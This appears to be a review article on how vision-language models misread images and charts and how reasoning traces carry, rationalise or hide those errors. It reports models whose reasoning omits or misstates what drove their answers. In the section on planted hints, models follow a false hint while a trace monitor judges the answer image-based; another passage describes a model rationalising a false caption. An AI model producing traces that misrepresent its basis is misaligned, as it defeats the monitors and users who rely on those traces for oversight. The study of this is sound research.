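A quarter of the image pairs come from MathVista, a benchmark that includes statistical charts. On those pairs, the same model's accuracy fell from 84.5% to 36.5% after the swap. Shi and colleagues don't report charts separately, but this result is the closest these experiments come to testing data reading. Zhang's experiment covers only spatial relations with two possible answers, so applying its findings to the colours and values of charts is an inference.

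Propagation seems likely in charts, since Wang and colleagues found that models work well when they have the values as text. The damage may be smaller than with shapes, though. A false statement about which shape is in front leaves the model only the wrong option to choose, while a bar misread as 52 instead of 50 is 4% off and would still pass ChartAnchor's 5% tolerance. Amplification is harder to predict because it depends on whether the values and colours a model writes down are less accurate than those it uses when it answers directly, and none of these experiments measured that.

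### Planted captions and false starts

Researchers can also test the influence of text by supplying the misreading themselves. Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, did this with five reasoning models that other teams had trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They either put a false caption in the question or wrote a false opening for the model's reasoning and let the model continue. In one example, from the *Supplementary Material for On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, the model has to count the chairs in a picture, and the planted text gives the number as five.

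Both methods substantially lowered accuracy. In Vision-R1 and VLAA-Thinker, a false opening reduced the probability of the right option almost to zero. Much of that probability returned when the planted text ended with a phrase such as "but I think", so the models had not lost the ability to answer. Accuracy tended to fall further when Zhao and colleagues added the option "I'm not sure", so the problem was not that the models had to guess.

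These results show that errors in text written by someone else can carry over into a model's final answer. They don't show how often models make such errors unprompted, which Zhang's count of losses adds. Trusting a caption may also be reasonable, because users often know things that the picture doesn't show. In the same tests, true captions raised accuracy.

The clearest case of rationalisation comes from a closed model. Given a false caption that mentioned a bucket, the model reinterpreted a cooler in the image as the bucket, so that the image matched the caption. ChartAnchor's explanation requires a model to do something similar with its own misreading. The bucket case is a single example with a planted caption, so it shows that this behaviour occurs but not that it is common.

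Text lock-in was not universal, as some models gave the right answer after a false opening even though their reasoning had concluded something else. In the supplement's example, a model's reasoning concludes that a room has one curtain, but the model then correctly chooses two. Zhao and colleagues found that the models least affected by false openings were also the ones whose reasoning and answers disagreed most often. False openings affected these models less partly because they did not rely on their text when answering.

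As Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B by reinforcement learning, its accuracy rose, but its answers generally became less consistent with its reasoning. They then added true and false captions and openings to about 40% of the spatial and counting questions. The model learned to withstand false captions but improved less on false openings. They suspect that models treat a caption as optional information and an opening as something they must continue. Results also varied widely between repeated training runs, so small differences between these methods mean little.

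Four closed models, including OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, lost less accuracy, and their answers agreed with their reasoning more often. The comparison is inexact because the team couldn't write directly into a closed model's reasoning and had to instruct the model to begin with the false statement.

### Models that check the image again

Some recent closed models can override what they have written. Zhang gave each of six closed models its own earlier reasoning without the conclusion, then showed it the twin image and asked for a letter. The scenes were difficult, with thin overlaps, low contrast and distracting shapes. For comparison, the models also reasoned from scratch about each image. The table shows the image's effect, E, in points.

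| Model | New reasoning for each image | Original reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 72.7 | 74.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 95.3 | 92.0 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 58.0 | 1.3 |
| HY4 | 44.0 | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 21.3 | 2.7 |

The first three models followed the new image as closely as if they had never written about the old one. The other three behaved like the open models. But Zhang had queried those three with reasoning turned off, while Claude reasoned privately before every answer about a twin and GPT-6 Astra before most of them. The difference between the groups may therefore reflect the reasoning setting more than the models. On easier scenes, GPT-6 Astra also followed the image in all 59 pairs where it used no private reasoning, so a model doesn't always need to reason again to follow the new image.

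A model can also detect that an image has changed without correcting its mistake, because checking again helps only if the second reading is better than the first. In 17 of Claude's 150 cases, its written relation was false for the original image. The image's effect in those cases was −52.9 points, which means that Claude tended to change its answer when the image changed, but to the wrong one each time. It probably misread both images in the same way.

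Zhang tried several ways of reducing lock-in without further training. One method made the model rewrite any sentence that overturned its direct answer. Where reasoning had significantly lowered accuracy, this recovered 9.8 to 21.8 points, but it never significantly beat direct answering. It also lost at least 59% of the cases in which reasoning had corrected a wrong answer. Because the method favours the direct answer, it can't do much better than direct answering.

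Fine-tuning had a larger effect. In a pilot with Qwen3-VL-8B, Zhang used 5,040 training examples, each combining a computer-drawn scene with a passage of the model's own reasoning. The correct answer always came from the image. One version paired each passage only with its original scene, so the text was wrong in 13.3% of examples. The other paired each passage with both the original scene and its twin, so the text was wrong in half of them.

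| Measure | Before training | Text usually right | Text wrong half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| E on mirrored photographs, reasoning fixed | 1.3 | 90.7 | 93.4 |
| E on photographs with pasted objects, reasoning fixed | 2.9 | 51.7 | 58.9 |
| Answers that follow the text when the pasted-object image is blank grey | 96.3% | 83.7% | 65.6% |
| Change in accuracy from reasoning, main question set | −3.0 | −0.1 | +0.1 |

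Although the training used only drawn scenes, the model learned to consult real photographs. The mirrored-photograph test is the easier of the two because training included the same form of question and the same mirroring. The last two rows suggest a drawback to training on more contradictions. Following the text is sensible when there is no image, but the version trained on more contradictions did so much less often. Reasoning no longer harmed either version's answers, but it didn't improve them, as one would expect if the model answers these questions from the image regardless of what it has written.

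## What can a reader learn from the reasoning trace?

A reasoning trace can help a user catch a misreading if the user compares it with the image. If a model answers only that sales rose by 37.5%, the user has to redo the whole problem to find the mistake. If it also writes that the 2023 bar reaches 55, the user can check that value by looking at the bar. Without the image, the trace is much less useful, because a misreading usually looks just like a correct reading. The model's confidence and its expressions of doubt are also poor guides to whether a reading is correct.

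### Checking the steps against the image

*Journey Before Destination* (Uppaal, Htut and colleagues, 2025) splits traces into perception steps and reasoning steps, then uses other vision-language models to judge whether the image supports each perception step. This can reveal a correct answer that rests on a false description of the image, which a test of final answers would miss.

A reasoning trace can misread the image and still look sound to a reader. *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models* (Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two lines cross, angle 1 is 50°, and the task is to find angle 2. The angles are opposite each other in the diagram, so angle 2 is also 50°. In its trace, Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking misidentified them as adjacent angles on a straight line, subtracted 50 from 180 and answered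 130°. The arithmetic and the rule about adjacent angles are both correct, so someone who read only the text would have no reason to object.

People may also check an answer less carefully when it comes with an explanation. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 308 people used a text-based language model. Explanations made them rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. They relied less on incorrect answers when the explanations contained inconsistencies, but when a model misreads a bar and then does the arithmetic correctly, its trace contains no inconsistency.

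In *PRISM-Bench*, Qian, Wan and colleagues (2025) tested how well models can find the first wrong step in a solution they are given. They took 1,044 visual puzzles from an exercise book and had OpenAI's o3 turn the printed solutions into numbered steps. For each puzzle, o3 then put an error into one randomly chosen step and rewrote the later steps to follow from it. Human annotators reviewed the results. The table shows four of the 21 models tested.

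| Model | First wrong step found, all errors | First wrong step found, visual and spatial errors | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkyWork-R1V3-38B | 62.3% | 62.5% | 26.9% |
| MiniCPM-V-4.5 | 58.1% | 46.5% | 26.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 57.0% | 42.4% | 28.6% |
| GPT-5 | 52.6% | 54.2% | 37.7% |

SkyWork had the best overall score but still missed more than a third of the errors. Three of the four models solved the puzzles barely more often than they would have by guessing among four options, yet they could often find the error in a written solution. All four models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

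In one puzzle, the correct solution counts three crossings in each figure of the second row. The altered solution counts four, and its later steps follow logically from that number. MiniCPM-V-4.5 marked the previous step as the error, although that step was right that all the figures in a row have the same number of crossings. A misread chart value is similarly hard to detect, because the steps after it can be consistent with the wrong value.

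Some of the benchmark's labels are debatable. In one published example, the only labelled error is that two steps are swapped, and the solution still reaches the right answer. SkyWork and GPT-5 both scored lowest on the category that includes such swaps.

Three of the four models compared were less accurate at identifying the wrong step when asked to reason first. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy fell from 57.0% to 35.9%, while GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking's rose slightly, from 43.8% to 45.3%. Some of the losses may come from responses that reached the length limit before naming a step.

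### Where models invent details

Some passages in a trace are less reliable than others. Ma, Suo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Models*, divided traces into segments and labelled each "normal" or "divergent". In a divergent segment, the model moves between ideas by association and relies less on what the image shows. GPT-5 proposed the labels, and three graduate-level annotators checked them. The hallucination rate was about five times higher in divergent segments than in normal ones.

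Part of this difference may follow from the definition, because text that goes beyond the image is more likely to mention things that aren't in it. The annotators may also have been more likely to label a segment divergent if they noticed an invented object. The analysis mainly used one model, R1-Onevision-7B, and tasks such as describing a photograph in detail, so the ratio could be quite different for charts.

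The finding is still somewhat useful to readers. A remark that sales probably grew because of a new product needs more support than a description of the axis. But "the 2023 bar reaches 55" is also a plain description, which an annotator would probably label normal, so a reader looking for speculative passages would not catch it if it were wrong.

Ma and colleagues also found a correlation above 0.96 between hallucinations in the trace and hallucinations in the answer. They conclude that the errors start in the reasoning and spread to the answer. A difficult image could cause hallucinations in both, so the correlation is weaker evidence than the experiments in which Zhang edited the text and the answer changed.

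### When the answer is settled

Later steps in a trace often repeat an early decision. Sánchez Villegas and colleagues tested 18 open models on multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and general science, with at most five short reasoning steps per question. As in Zhang's tests, they recorded the probability each model gave to each option before any reasoning and after every step.

The probabilities for questions that models eventually got right diverged early from those for questions they got wrong. When the final answer was wrong, the probability of that option stayed high or rose as the reasoning continued. The team calls this answer inertia, a tendency to reinforce an early answer instead of revising it. Four later steps that agree with the first may therefore add little evidence that it was right.

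Inertia is only a tendency, as Qwen3-VL-8B's results on 436 geometry problems show. The problems came in several versions, including one with the full text beside the diagram and one with everything inside the image. The percentages below come from the published counts.

| Version of Qwen3-VL-8B | Problem format | Wrong first answers corrected | Right first answers overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-thinking | Full text and diagram | 96 of 164 (59%) | 30 of 272 (11%) |
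| Non-thinking | Image only | 146 of 283 (52%) | 47 of 153 (31%) |
| Thinking | Full text and diagram | 185 of 309 (60%) | 5 of 127 (4%) |
| Thinking | Image only | 162 of 328 (49%) | 16 of 108 (15%) |

Reasoning corrected about half or more of the wrong first answers in every row. The thinking version's first answers were right 25% to 29% of the time, about as often as guesses would be, so they hardly count as commitments.

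Reasoning helped less when the model had to get everything from the image. For the non-thinking version, the share of wrong answers that reasoning corrected, minus the share of right answers it overturned, fell from 48 to 21 percentage points. The paper's discussion describes the opposite trend for non-thinking models in general, but its counts for this model don't support that.

A reader can't tell from the trace when reasoning has overturned a right answer, because the trace doesn't record what the model would have answered beforehand. In the example with the crossing lines, Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking favoured the correct 50° before reasoning. It switched to 130° after an opening sentence introducing the problem, before it had written anything about how the angles were related. The false description may therefore have resulted from the wrong answer rather than caused it.

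A model that already favours an answer is likely to write text that fits it. That would be rationalisation, but it isn't evidence that the model meant to deceive. The model may also have misread a diagram from the start.

### Why confidence can rise after a misreading

The probabilities a model gives to the tokens of its answer are a common measure of its confidence. Users or software can use them to send the least confident answers to a person for checking. *The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) reports that reasoning makes this measure less reliable.

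Suppose, as an illustration, that a model reads the 2023 bar as 50 in 60% of its attempts and as 55 in the other 40%. Once it has written 55 and used it in the calculation, 37.5% is the obvious answer, and the model might give it a probability of 99%. Had it written 50, it would have been just as sure of 25%. The measured confidence is

P(answer | image, question, trace)

but the model's uncertainty was about which value to write in the trace. By the time it answers, the probability mostly reflects whether the answer agrees with the text. Repeating the value can make the answer more predictable still, without making the reading any more accurate. Welch and colleagues call this effect implicit answer conditioning. In one of their examples, a model gives a length as 3 inches when the truth is 2, both with and without reasoning, but it is more confident with reasoning.

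The study tested four models with and without a reasoning prompt, and also the thinking version of one of them. It scored each confidence measure by how well the measure ranked right answers above wrong ones. A score of 1 means a perfect ranking, and 0 means one no better than chance. The table gives results for Qwen3-VL-8B on MathVista.

| Measure | Direct answer | Reasoning prompt | Thinking version |
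|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 63.6% | 70.4% | 80.3% |
| Ranking score, probability of the answer | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Ranking score, model asked whether it is right | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.29 |
| Ranking score, agreement among ten attempts | 0.35 | 0.68 | 0.77 |

The thinking version was the most accurate, but its answer probabilities were almost useless for finding its mistakes. Agreement among separate attempts worked much better. In the bar example, ten attempts would give roughly six answers of 25% and four of 37.5%, a disagreement that would reveal the uncertainty.

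Agreement can't expose a misreading that the model makes every time. This may matter more for perception than Welch and colleagues' overall results suggest. With a reasoning prompt, agreement became a better guide for all four models on the three benchmarks that involve knowledge or reasoning. The fourth benchmark, which asks for the breed of a cat or dog, is the closest to a pure test of perception, and there agreement's ranking score fell for all four models.

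To test their explanation, Welch and colleagues hid every mention of the final answer in Qwen3-VL-8B's traces and remeasured the model's confidence in that answer. On OK-VQA, a set of knowledge questions about images, the ranking score rose from 0.14 to 0.48, close to the 0.50 for direct answers. Hiding an equal number of random tokens raised it only to 0.21. On MathVista, hiding the answer raised the score only from 0.12 to 0.20, compared with 0.52 for direct answers. The evidence for the explanation is weaker on MathVista, but the result doesn't rule it out, because a calculation can determine an answer without stating it.

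### Stated confidence and expressions of doubt

When a model gives its confidence as a single number, a user can't tell from a low score whether to check the model's reading of the bar or its arithmetic. *VL-Calibration* (2026) therefore trains models to give separate scores for perception and reasoning.

These confidence scores may still have little to do with what the model wrote. In *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) replaced the description of the image in a trace with a substantially different one and asked for the confidence score again. The score barely changed in about 40% of comparisons with Qwen3-VL-4B, and in 82% to 90% with a version trained by the VL-Calibration method. This isn't always a fault, since the model still has the image and can use it to judge the question, but a high score doesn't show that the description in the trace is accurate.

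Remarks such as "wait" or "let me recheck" were no better as warnings. At least one appeared in 22.5% of Qwen3-VL-4B's traces and 57.2% of the trained version's. Yang and colleagues measured confidence just before and after each remark and found no consistent fall in either model. A user who sees several such remarks followed by a confidence of 9 out of 10 can't assume that rechecking has resolved the model's uncertainty.

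### Hints that change the answer

Traces can also leave out what led the model to an answer. Sánchez Villegas and colleagues tested this with geometry problems shown entirely in the image, using only problems that the model usually solved without a hint. They added a false hint in the text, such as a remark that a Stanford professor had answered B. Most types of hint made the models choose the suggested answer more often.

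Another model, Qwen3-VL-32B, then read the traces as a monitor. In one test, it was told about the hint and had to judge whether the hint had influenced the answer. In the other, it wasn't told about the hint and had to judge whether the answer was based on the image. The second test is closer to a user's situation, because users rarely know what might have misled a model.

The older, non-thinking Qwen2.5-VL models rarely mentioned the hint, but their short traces often contained contradictions. In one, the 7-billion-parameter model calculated an angle of 55°, noted that this wasn't among the options, and chose the hinted 90°. The monitor told about the hint failed to detect its influence, while the one that checked the trace only against the image correctly rejected it.

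The results for the Qwen3-VL thinking models were the reverse. These models mentioned hints more often, which helped the monitor for detecting hint use. The other monitor tended to treat their long descriptions of the diagram as evidence that the answer came from the image. In one trace, the 32-billion-parameter model correctly worked out that the answer was D, then chose C because the professor had chosen it. That monitor still classified the answer as based on the image.

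Sánchez Villegas and colleagues conclude that long, fluent reasoning can hide a model's reliance on text. This example supports a narrower conclusion, because the reason the model changed its answer is explicit in the trace. The monitor also failed to follow its instruction to reject answers that contradict what the model had observed in the image. A careful human reader would probably have noticed the change.

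### Descriptions without an image

No-Image++ showed that models can describe details of a blank image. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem in leading commercial models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, when they received no image. On average, the models confidently described visual details, such as car number plates and medical findings, more than 60% of the time, without mentioning that the image was missing.

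On six benchmarks, four commercial models kept an average of 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy when the images were missing, partly because many questions are multiple choice or contain clues in their wording. Asadi and colleagues report no noticeable difference between the visual descriptions in traces produced without images and those in traces produced with them. They conclude that readers can't tell from a trace whether the model used the image.

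A user can check whether a statement in the trace, such as "the blue bar is 40", is true, but can't tell from the statement how the model got the 40. The model may have measured the bar, or it may have guessed from the title and the other values. If the value is correct, the difference may not matter for that chart, but it does matter if the user takes the value as evidence that the model will read the next chart properly.

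Some models crop or mark parts of the image as they reason, but these images may not show what the answer was based on. *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (2025) found that altering them hardly changed the models' answers, whereas altering the text changed the answers substantially.

To find out whether an answer depends on the image, a reader needs a test outside the trace, such as Zhang's twin images. *Mirage Probes* (2026) instead compares a model's answers to the same question with and without the image. This comparison can be inconclusive. If the answer stays the same, the model may not have used the image, or it may have read the image correctly and reached the answer it would have guessed without it.

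## Can training, tools or checking reduce these errors?

Training, tools and checking can all reduce misreadings, but most gains on realistic images are a few percentage points. The largest gains come from small models learning artificial puzzles and from a strong model that rebuilds a chart as code before it answers. The methods also address different causes of error, so one that corrects where a model looks may not help a model that never learned to read a bar accurately.

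### Why training favours reasoning

Wu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On Asymmetric Optimization of Reasoning and Perception in Vision-Language Model Post-Training*, trained two small models, Qwen3-VL-2B and InternVL3.5-2B, on two kinds of image puzzle. One was Sudoku. The other showed points joined by lines, and the model had to colour the points with as few colours as possible so that no two joined points matched. The model first wrote out the image as text, which was a grid of digits for Sudoku and a list of connections for the colouring puzzle, and then solved the puzzle. The team scored perception by comparing the model's text with the correct text, and scored reasoning by giving the model the correct text and having it solve the puzzle.

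Supervised fine-tuning improved reasoning far more than perception. On Sudoku, Qwen gained 43.6 points in reasoning accuracy and 9.8 in perception accuracy, while InternVL gained 44.8 and 0.2.

The cause appears to be the length of each part. Ordinary training averages the model's error, called the loss, over every token in an example, and the written reading takes up only 2.2% of the tokens in the colouring task and 2.5% in Sudoku. When Qwen learned the colouring task, the reading contributed 1.3% of the loss, so the model had little to gain from reading better. Wu and colleagues therefore averaged the two parts separately and chose how much each should count:

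loss = λ × (average loss on the reading) + (1 − λ) × (average loss on the reasoning)

Setting λ to 0.022 roughly reproduces ordinary training on the colouring task. The team tried five values from 0.1 to 0.9, and higher values improved perception but weakened reasoning. They also tested NGDiff, an existing method that sets the balance automatically by giving less weight to whichever part of the training would otherwise change the model more. The table gives the share of puzzles that each model solved from the image.

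| Training | Qwen, colouring | InternVL, colouring | Qwen, Sudoku | InternVL, Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 9.8% | 10.6% | 6.4% | 0.8% |
| Best fixed weight | 21.0% | 20.6% | 18.4% | 14.6% |
| NGDiff | 25.0% | 20.6% | 22.0% | 19.0% |

Reinforcement learning also improved reasoning more than perception, but reweighting the tokens made results worse. With equal weights, Qwen's accuracy on the colouring task fell from 18.8% to 13.2%. Here the problem seems to be the reward, which is given only for a correct final answer, so a model gets nothing for a perfect reading if its reasoning then fails. The reward's correlation was 0.34 to 0.43 with correct reading and 0.65 to 1.00 with reasoning that was correct given the model's own reading. This comparison may exaggerate the difference in Sudoku, because a grid with a misread digit often has no valid solution, so reasoning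 correctly from the model's own reading often requires that reading to be right.

Adding a separate reward for correct reading raised accuracy by 2.0 to 6.0 points in three of the four settings and lowered it by 1.6 points in the fourth. Outside artificial puzzles, developers rarely have the true reading to check against. In one test, Gemini 3 Flash judged the readings instead, and Qwen scored 21.0% on the colouring task, close to its 22.4% with the true readings.

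The effects were much smaller on ordinary benchmarks. Training with NGDiff on general visual questions raised Qwen3-VL-2B's score from 61.2 to 64.5 on HallusionBench and from 22.6 to 23.9 on MMMU-Pro, but left its MathVerse score unchanged. The perception reward added at most 1.3 points on any of the three. Still, the puzzle results suggest how a thinking model could become much better at reasoning but only slightly better at reading, even if reasoning does not harm reading.

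### Penalising the right step

Suppose a model reads the earlier sales chart correctly, as 40 and 50, but divides by 50 and answers 20%. Ordinary reinforcement learning then makes every token of the response less likely, including the correct readings. This is a credit-assignment problem, because the training signal doesn't identify the step that failed. Wang, Xu and colleagues (*Bad Seeing or Bad Thinking?*, ICML 2026) try to solve it by making the model write its observations and reasoning in separately marked blocks.

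A second model, which can read only text, then receives the question and the observations but not the image. The observations get a reward of 1 if this model reaches the right answer and 0 otherwise. If the observations are "2022: 40, 2023: 50", the second model can work out the 25% increase, so a wrong answer from the first model must come from its reasoning. If the first model misread the 2023 value as 55, the second model will also fail, and the error comes from the reading.

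For a response with a wrong answer, the advantage A is usually negative, which makes its tokens less likely. The method changes A for the observation tokens only:

- if the observations passed the test, A becomes A + a|A|, a milder penalty
- if they failed, A becomes A − b|A|, a harsher one

Here a and b are positive constants. The table gives Qwen2.5-VL-7B's published scores, averaged over three benchmarks of fine visual detail (V\*Bench, HRBench and InfoVQA) and three of reasoning (EMMA, MMMU and MathVista).

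| Version | Visual detail | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 73.8 | 48.0 |
| Separate blocks, no training | 71.0 | 45.2 |
| Reward for the answer only | 77.4 | 53.5 |
| Reward for observations added | 80.0 | 53.1 |
| Penalties adjusted as well | 82.6 | 53.3 |

The reward and the adjusted penalties each raised visual detail scores by about 2.6 points and barely changed reasoning scores, as expected if they improve perception specifically. Asking for separate blocks without any training lowered both averages, so the format alone does not help.

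However, the reward depends on whether the observations are sufficient for the answer, not whether they are true. An observation block containing only "sales rose by 25%" would pass. The text-only model agreed with human judges in 86.3% of 979 cases, but the judges also assessed whether the text was sufficient, without comparing it with the image. Vision-Anchored Policy Optimization rewards truth more directly by making a model judge claims about the image as it reasons.

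### Rewards for redrawn charts

Charts provide a better reference for checking answers, because many training images come with the program that drew them. *Chart Specification* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2026) uses these programs to reward a model for what its code draws, whether or not the code resembles the original. The software reduces the model's program and the original to descriptions of the chart's type, panels, axes, series and data. If a program produces values only when it runs, the software takes them from the finished plot. It can therefore compare box plots by their medians and quartiles, avoiding the problem Niu and colleagues found with scoring raw measurements that the chart does not show.

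The rewards come in stages. A response loses 2 points if it skips the written reasoning, and a program gains 0.5 if it runs and loses 1 if it crashes. The software then checks the chart type and the number and arrangement of panels. If any of these is wrong, the model gets no points for details such as axis ranges, series labels and data values.

He and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 3,996 charts in this way and tested it on ChartMimic. The share of its programs that ran rose from 69.2% to 93.5%. The last two columns of the table divide each score by that share, on the assumption that crashed programs scored zero.

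| Score | Before | After | Before, adjusted | After, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | 59.8 | 92.8 | 86.4 | 99.3 |
| Chart type | 55.6 | 82.0 | 80.3 | 87.7 |
| Text | 48.6 | 80.5 | 70.2 | 86.1 |
| Colour | 44.4 | 67.0 | 64.2 | 71.7 |

On this assumption, about two-thirds of the gain in colour came from programs that no longer crashed. The adjustment is approximate because another model's layout score in the same comparison is higher than its share of working programs. The scores also leave out data values, so they can't show whether rewarding data accuracy improved it.

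When the model was trained on a smaller set of 3,008 charts and rewarded only for format and working code, its programs ran 97.3% of the time, but its text score on another benchmark, Plot2Code, fell from 47.1 to 36.8. Without the other rewards, it had apparently learned to write programs that were unlikely to fail but less faithful to the chart.

He and colleagues also trained a version without written reasoning, using the same rewards. The average of the four ChartMimic scores was 78.4 with reasoning and 77.3 without it. More programs ran with reasoning (90.2% against 88.5%), and dividing each average by the share of programs that ran makes the two versions practically level, at 86.9 with reasoning and 87.3 without. They suggest that reasoning helps the model get details such as colour codes and legend positions right. Their main evidence is a 2.9-point gain in Plot2Code's text score, which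 doesn't measure colour.

### Choosing between code and words

A model can also answer a question about a chart by writing code that puts the values in a table and calculates from them. This keeps the arithmetic exact, but the answer depends entirely on the values the model entered. Tang, Ma and colleagues (2025) found in *Visual Programmability* that a model trained to always use code answered 71.6% of questions correctly on ChartX, a set of neatly structured charts, but only 18.4% on CharXiv's scientific figures. The model often calculated correctly from made-up numbers.

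A question is called visually programmable if code can represent what it requires. This depends on the question as well as the chart. On one chart with a logarithmic axis, code is suitable for counting the lines but a poor choice for reading one line's value at a given point, because that value is hard to extract precisely.

Tang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to begin each response by choosing code or direct visual reasoning, which here still means reasoning in words. The reward has four parts:

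R = 0.8 × answer + 0.3 × choice + 0.15 × data + 0.05 × format

The choice reward depends on labels that mark in advance which questions suit code. The data reward applies only to code and compares the model's table with the true one. The first three columns of numbers below give accuracy after reinforcement learning.

| Benchmark | Always words | Always code | Model chooses | Share of questions where it chose code |
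|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChartX | 61.5% | 64.0% | 65.6% | 76.0% |
| ChartBench | 52.8% | 54.0% | 54.8% | 66.6% |
| ChartQA | 86.6% | 86.7% | 86.4% | 98.3% |
| CharXiv | 43.8% | 41.9% | 44.3% | 10.1% |
| Average | 61.2% | 61.7% | 62.8% | – |

The model learned to decide whether to use code depending on the chart. Without the choice reward, it used code either always or never. But choosing scored only 1.1 points higher than always using code. A 3-billion-parameter version did worse when it could choose (51.6%) than when it always used code (56.5%).

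Reading the values correctly mattered more than the choice of method. On ChartX, the model answered 85.6% of questions correctly when its table's accuracy score was above 0.8, and 48.4% when that score was below 0.6. Some of that gap may reflect harder charts.

### Redirecting attention

All these methods retrain the model, but Peng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Deeper Thought, Weaker Aim*, adjust its attention while it answers. In their tests on questions about text in photographs, models asked to reason often described the scene correctly but still answered wrongly, and their attention was more scattered than when they answered directly. They therefore propose that reasoning models make these errors because they attend to the wrong parts of the image, which could happen without any drop in their total attention to it.

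Their method, Visual Region-Guided Attention, works on attention heads. These are units that operate side by side in each layer, each with its own attention weights. For every head, the method calculates two quantities. R is the average attention to a visual token divided by the average attention to any token. H measures how widely the head spreads its attention over the image:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

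where pᵢ is the share of the head's attention to the image that goes to visual token i. Heads that attend more to the image generally spread their attention more widely too, so the method looks for exceptions. It keeps the heads with high R and picks those with the lowest H/R.

The method then averages the attention of these heads to find the part of the image that matters for the question. Some background patches attract attention regardless of the question, so the method subtracts the attention pattern of heads that appear to respond mainly to background. Finally, it multiplies the selected heads' attention to the important tokens by 1 + γ, where γ is a positive constant, and rescales the weights so that their total stays the same.

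When Peng and colleagues blocked the selected heads' access to the image, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy fell from 86.9% to 40.5%, while blocking the same number of random heads had no effect. Strengthening the selected heads had a much smaller effect. Across four models and three benchmarks, accuracy rose in ten of twelve comparisons, with a median gain of about 0.9 points. Changes ranged from a loss of 1.3 points to a gain of 7.3. The newest model, Qwen3-VL-30B, gained about 1 point on two benchmarks and lost 1.2 on the third. The comparison doesn't include direct answering, so it doesn't show how much of the loss from reasoning the method recovers. None of the three benchmarks is specifically about charts.

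### Giving the model image tools

Enlarging part of the image and encoding it again might restore detail that the encoder lost, which redirecting attention can't do. Zhu, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *VTC-Bench* with 680 questions and 32 image-processing tools. The tools can crop, rotate and enlarge an image, isolate a range of colours or measure an area. Each model answered without tools, then by writing code that used them, then by calling them through a ready-made interface. The table shows accuracy in that order.

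| Model | 100 chart questions | 105 measurement questions | 90 colour questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 43 → 56 → 47% | 35 → 50 → 39% | 36 → 42 → 44% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 51 → 60 → 59% | 46 → 54 → 50% | 38 → 50 → 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44 → 37 → 38% | 41 → 35 → 45% | 32 → 31 → 40% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B Instruct | 33 → 26 → 32% | 41 → 40 → 38% | 39 → 36 → 41% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B Thinking | 38 → 37 → 35% | 39 → 36 → 32% | 39 → 37 → 39% |

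Tools helped GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro with all three skills, including colour and measurement, which the "Thinking Paradox" calls weak. They made little difference to the open models or made them worse. The ready-made tools lowered chart accuracy from 37% to 21% for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL Instruct. With about 100 questions per category, a change of 5 points could easily be chance, but this 16-point drop is probably too large to be. The benchmark favours tools, because many of its images are rotated, blurred or otherwise degraded in ways the tools can repair. All these models now have successors, which may use tools better.

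Zhu and colleagues describe two ways models went wrong when using tools. In one example, a model drew circles and lines at guessed coordinates without first measuring any positions. In another, a model gave a tool's output as its answer without checking it against the picture. This resembles text lock-in, except that the error comes from the tool. Models also used tools inefficiently. GPT-5.2 made about 13 tool calls per question with the ready-made interface, and only 17% of them contributed to its answer.

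The same benchmark compares the Instruct and Thinking versions of Qwen3-VL at four sizes. These are their results without tools, with Instruct first. The last column covers 50 questions about reading degraded text.

| Size | Chart | Measurement | Colour | Degraded text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 27 → 33% | 31 → 40% | 33 → 29% | 32 → 20% |
| 30B-A3B | 23 → 31% | 42 → 30% | 32 → 32% | 42 → 16% |
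| 32B | 37 → 32% | 31 → 41% | 34 → 32% | 28 → 20% |
| 235B | 33 → 38% | 41 → 39% | 39 → 39% | 42 → 34% |

The Thinking versions did better than the Instruct versions on charts at three of the four sizes, were inconsistent on measurement and never did better on colour. This looks a little like ChartAnchor's claim, although the differences in colour are at most four questions. The clearest difference is in reading text, where the Thinking versions did worse at every size, as they also did on OCRBench. The Thinking versions made somewhat better use of the ready-made tools, which raised their overall accuracy at three sizes, by 1.0 to 3.7 points. The Instruct versions gained at only one size, by 0.3 points.

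### Describing first and reasoning second

A simpler remedy is to have the model describe an image carefully before it tries to solve the problem. *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on puzzles in the style of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). In these puzzles, the solver works out a rule from a few example pictures and applies it to a new one. A model first described each picture separately, so that it couldn't compare pictures and guess the rule. It then solved the puzzle using both the pictures and the descriptions.

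| Puzzle set | Model | Ordinary method | Descriptions first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ARC | GPT-4o | 8.1% | 20.1% |
| Bongard-LOGO | GPT-4o | 62.0% | 73.0% |
| ACRE | LLaVA-1.5 | 22.0% | 34.5% |

Better descriptions helped even more. When GPT-4o wrote the descriptions for ACRE and the much weaker LLaVA-1.5 did the reasoning, accuracy reached 82.5%, not far below GPT-4o's own 93.0%.

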